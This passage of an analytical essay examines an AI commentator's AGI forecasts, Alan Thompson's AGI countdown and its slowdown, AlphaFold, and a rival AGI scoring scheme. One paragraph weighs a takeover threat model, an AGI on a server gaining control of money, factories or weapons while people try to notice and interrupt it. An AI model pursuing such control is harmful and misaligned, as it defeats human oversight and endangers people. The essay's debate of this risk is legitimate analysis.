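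Dylan Curious wrote that the hide-and-seek teams had "no instructions" and called the result "synthetic intelligence". Nobody taught them the tactics, but the scoring gave them a goal. The experiment is good evidence that a simple reward can produce strategies its designers did not foresee. It provides little evidence about AGI, which requires breadth, because these agents could only play one game.

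GPT-4 is better evidence of breadth, and he cited Microsoft's "Sparks" paper on this point. He described such models as "peers, or maybe rivals". In 2023 he had written only that AI might have touched the "fringes" of AGI. His conclusion was now much stronger, although GPT-4 was two years old.

The "point of no return" could mean that nobody can stop AI's development, or that AI has already overtaken people. Dylan Curious's closing remark that humans are "no longer at the top" suggests the second meaning and, taken literally, would mean that AGI had arrived. Yet in April 2025 he was still reporting a gap of 6% and asking what would happen "if we hit AGI by 2027". The two newsletters are consistent only if he meant that the outcome was settled but still to come. In that case, the phrase does not indicate when AGI will arrive.

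### Speed, structure and AlphaFold

Dylan Curious also argues in the newsletter that a superintelligence would not be Einstein running a thousand times faster: "It's not speed—it's structure." He thinks people would be unable to understand it, just as ants cannot understand people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the two hosts have interviewed, made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "speed superintelligence" does what a human mind can do, only much faster, while a "quality superintelligence" is vastly smarter. If speed is enough, someone could turn an AGI into a superintelligence by running it on faster computers. If a superintelligence needs a different kind of mind, it may require another discovery first, and the gap after AGI could be long. Dylan Curious does not draw either conclusion.

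The comparison with ants is weaker than it looks, because ants have no writing or mathematics, which people use to follow ideas too long to hold in their heads. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, and Dylan Curious is wrong about structure. But an explanation that took a thousand years to read would be useless to anyone alive, so the two views may differ little in practice.

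His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A protein chain can fold in so many ways that no computer could try them all, so Dylan Curious was right that supercomputers could not solve the problem by brute force. He went on to call AlphaFold "a mind seeing in dimensions we don't have access to", but the failure of brute force shows only that the problem needed a better method.

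Much of that method is familiar to biologists. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. It also uses something researchers already knew, which is that two amino acids that tend to change together across related species are often close to each other in the folded protein. Scientists can check its predictions by experiment, but they cannot easily follow how millions of learned numbers combine to produce a particular shape.

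AlphaFold therefore supports a modest version of his claim, namely that a machine can solve a problem in a way no human expert would. It has no general intelligence, and it does not show that a more general machine would be incomprehensible.

### Doom Debates and two guests who disagree

On 2 October 2025, at least five months after the newsletter, both hosts appeared on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates. The published notes don't include either host's P(doom) or a date for AGI. Shapira lists a segment on "living with high P(doom)", but the high figure could be anyone's, including his own. His stated mission is to raise awareness of extinction from AGI.

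The three also discussed hunger strikes against AGI, a possible treaty and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they consider that outcome easier to predict than its date. Even a known P(doom) would not reveal Dylan Curious's timeline, because someone could think AGI safe or fatal whether they expect it in 2027 or 2060.

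Two guests on his show took very different positions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, warned in November 2025 of a turning point before 2030. In January 2026 Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, objected that stories in which AGI destroys humanity don't explain how it would do so.

People who share Yampolskiy's worry often answer that objection with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But a chess player starts with a full set of pieces and fixed rules. A program on a server would have to gain control of money, factories or weapons, and people could notice and interrupt it at each step. The two sides disagree about whether greater intelligence would reliably overcome those obstacles.

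Cronin's objection is about what AGI could do, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI before 2030. Yampolskiy gave the 2030 warning. Dylan Curious invited both guests, but that doesn't mean he endorsed Yampolskiy's warning or Cronin's doubts.

### His own episodes, May 2025 to mid-2026

According to MyPodcastData, the topics in the solo podcast's notes for 18 May 2025 included why the singularity "might already be here (just not how you think)". This resembles his 2023 idea that people might not recognise AGI when it came. The notes for 20 June include the question "Is AGI just around the corner?" but no answer.

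The countdown came up again on 25 June and 12 July, although Thompson had not changed the figure since April. Listeners might reasonably have assumed that it was still moving.

New language models appear in the notes mainly as products. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, "dethrones ChatGPT" in July, and the GPT-5 episode of 12 August is about everyday uses. Neither description mentions AGI. The notes for 2 August mention "a fresh take on the biggest threat in AI... and it's not AGI", but don't name the threat. Another topic that day was how to tell what is real, so he may have meant fakes. That danger already existed, so calling it the biggest threat would not imply that he thought AGI was far away.

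In June he had asked another AI YouTuber, Matthew Berman, which measures of intelligence he trusted. According to a summary on Dylan Curious's Rephonic page, Berman uses benchmarks, IQ tests and coding tests, but relies most on trying a model himself.

The most direct statement about timing is in Dylan Curious's notes for an episode from around December 2025. One of the "takeaways" is that AGI is "closer than many believe, with untapped potential in current systems". This could be his own view or the conclusion of an article he covered, and no year is given.

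The reasoning can be partly checked. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in June 2025 that the fundamental ideas needed for AGI already existed. In September 2026 researchers at Stanford and Caltech gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a set of ready-made movements for a humanoid robot. The model used them to explore an unfamiliar kitchen and fetch medicine from a drawer, with no training specific to that kitchen. This ability became visible only when the model was given the right tools. But better tools can only reveal abilities a system already has, and the models of late 2025 still could not learn continuously from experience.

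The episode about the countdown reaching 97% also featured a new general-purpose robot model. That may be Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which Thompson logged in April 2026. If so, the count had already been at 97% for three months. His newsletters on Helix and NEO also paired the number with a robot. None of these notes is later than June 2026, so they do not cover the rises to 98% and 99% or the release of GPT-6 Astra.

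### Why the countdown slowed

Thompson's count rose 11 points in six months, from 83% in October 2024 to 94% in April 2025. At that pace, it would have reached 100% around July 2025, but it was still at 94% that month. It gained only four points in the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026, then one more in September.

| Month | Countdown | Advance Thompson credited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 94% to 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5, which plans a robot's task and directs its movements |
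| November 2025 | 95% to 96% | Nested Learning, a Google design for models that keep learning |
| January 2026 | 96% to 97% | A plan to put Gemini models in Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 97% to 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body |
| September 2026 | 98% to 99% | Figure's Helix 2.5, which did housework in 30 unfamiliar homes |

Four of the five rises were for robotics. The January one was for an announcement of what two companies hoped to do.

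Language models improved greatly during these months, but Thompson no longer added points to his countdown for their progress. He had added a point in 2024 when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he added none in July 2025 when models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level. He also added none for Grok 4, explaining in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* that he was waiting for "further average human-like capabilities".

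The contrast with OpenAI's o3 is even greater. Thompson raised the count by four points in December 2024 for o3's results, which included 25.2% on FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, and he added no points. That same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems on which nine ordinary people had averaged 83.7%. Thompson knew of no other public text-only test on which average people still reliably beat the best models, but he kept the count at 98%.

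His later rule fits his definition of AGI better, but it means many of the points he gave for exam results in 2023 and 2024 were too generous. If he had applied the rule from the start, the count would have been lower in April 2025 and slowed less afterwards. The slowdown therefore reflects what Thompson rewards more than the speed of AI progress.

Robots are also improving quickly, but from a lower level. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of its attempts to screw one in. Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Thompson judged that Helix 2.5 had met Wozniak's coffee test "at scale", though making coffee was not one of the three tasks.

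He reserves the last point for assembling something with many small parts, such as IKEA furniture. GPT-6 Astra can already follow the manual. When shown photographs of half-built furniture, it found the mistakes or gave the right next step 80% of the time. But when it controlled robot arms, it fitted parts together with millimetre precision in only 10% of attempts. Thompson nevertheless ticks furniture for 2026 in his table of human abilities, although he writes in his log for November that the task remains open. The table has no tick for taste in any year, and he does not say whether the last point depends on it.

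A straight line from April 2025 to July 2026 reaches 100% around the end of February 2027. Extending the data by two months, to include September's rise, brings the date forward to about the end of 2026. Neither date is much use as a forecast, because the last point depends on one man's judgement of one kind of task. Expert opinion is also unsettled. In August 2026, for example, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, thought robots were two to ten years from handling 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings by voice command. In October, after trying GPT-6 on his robots, he said it could take as little as one to two years.

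### A rival score and Thompson's reply

A different way of measuring AGI gives a much lower figure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten mental abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

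| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at 58% in its first version, in October 2025, and at 57% in the current one. Thompson's countdown was at 95% when the paper came out. He gave GPT-5 no entry of its own but treated it as comparable to o3, at 88%.

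The choice of scale changes the apparent date of AGI by years. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, a model would reach 100% in early 2029. But two models are very little to base a trend on, and two scores of zero on an ability don't show when it will improve.

Thompson replied on 16 October 2025. His strongest objection was that AGI has always meant the level of the average person, so the paper was "moving the goalposts" by using a well-educated adult as its standard. That is a fair account of his own definition, but AGI has never had an agreed one, and Kurzweil also uses an educated human as his standard. Thompson also complained that the paper ignores the body, returning to the dispute over embodiment.

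He also called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory highly controversial. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors and a leading proponent of the theory, has described general intelligence as a "statistical artifact", which Thompson considered an odd basis for measuring it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, instead calls the theory the best-validated model of human mental abilities, but faults the definition for not saying whether a machine may rely on prompts. It also distinguishes the theory from the choices Hendrycks and his co-authors made in applying it to AI, such as how to weight each ability. They weighted the abilities equally, which is simple, but human test results don't require memory storage to count exactly as much as mathematics.

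Thompson's last objection was that some of the authors were biased, in particular "a long-time AI critic from NYU". Bias might explain their choice of standard, but it does not change GPT-5's results. Thompson's own reputation is tied to his countdown, so he could be suspected of bias too.

Lasting memory is a serious gap on both scales. Under the Hendrycks definition, a model that could not store new memories would score at most 90%. Thompson added his point for Nested Learning a month after his reply, because the design let a model keep learning after its initial training. In October 2026 Google researchers reported that their model had learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and retained both, while models trained by other methods forgot the first. Thompson called this kind of learning "one of the last missing pieces" and left the count at 99%.
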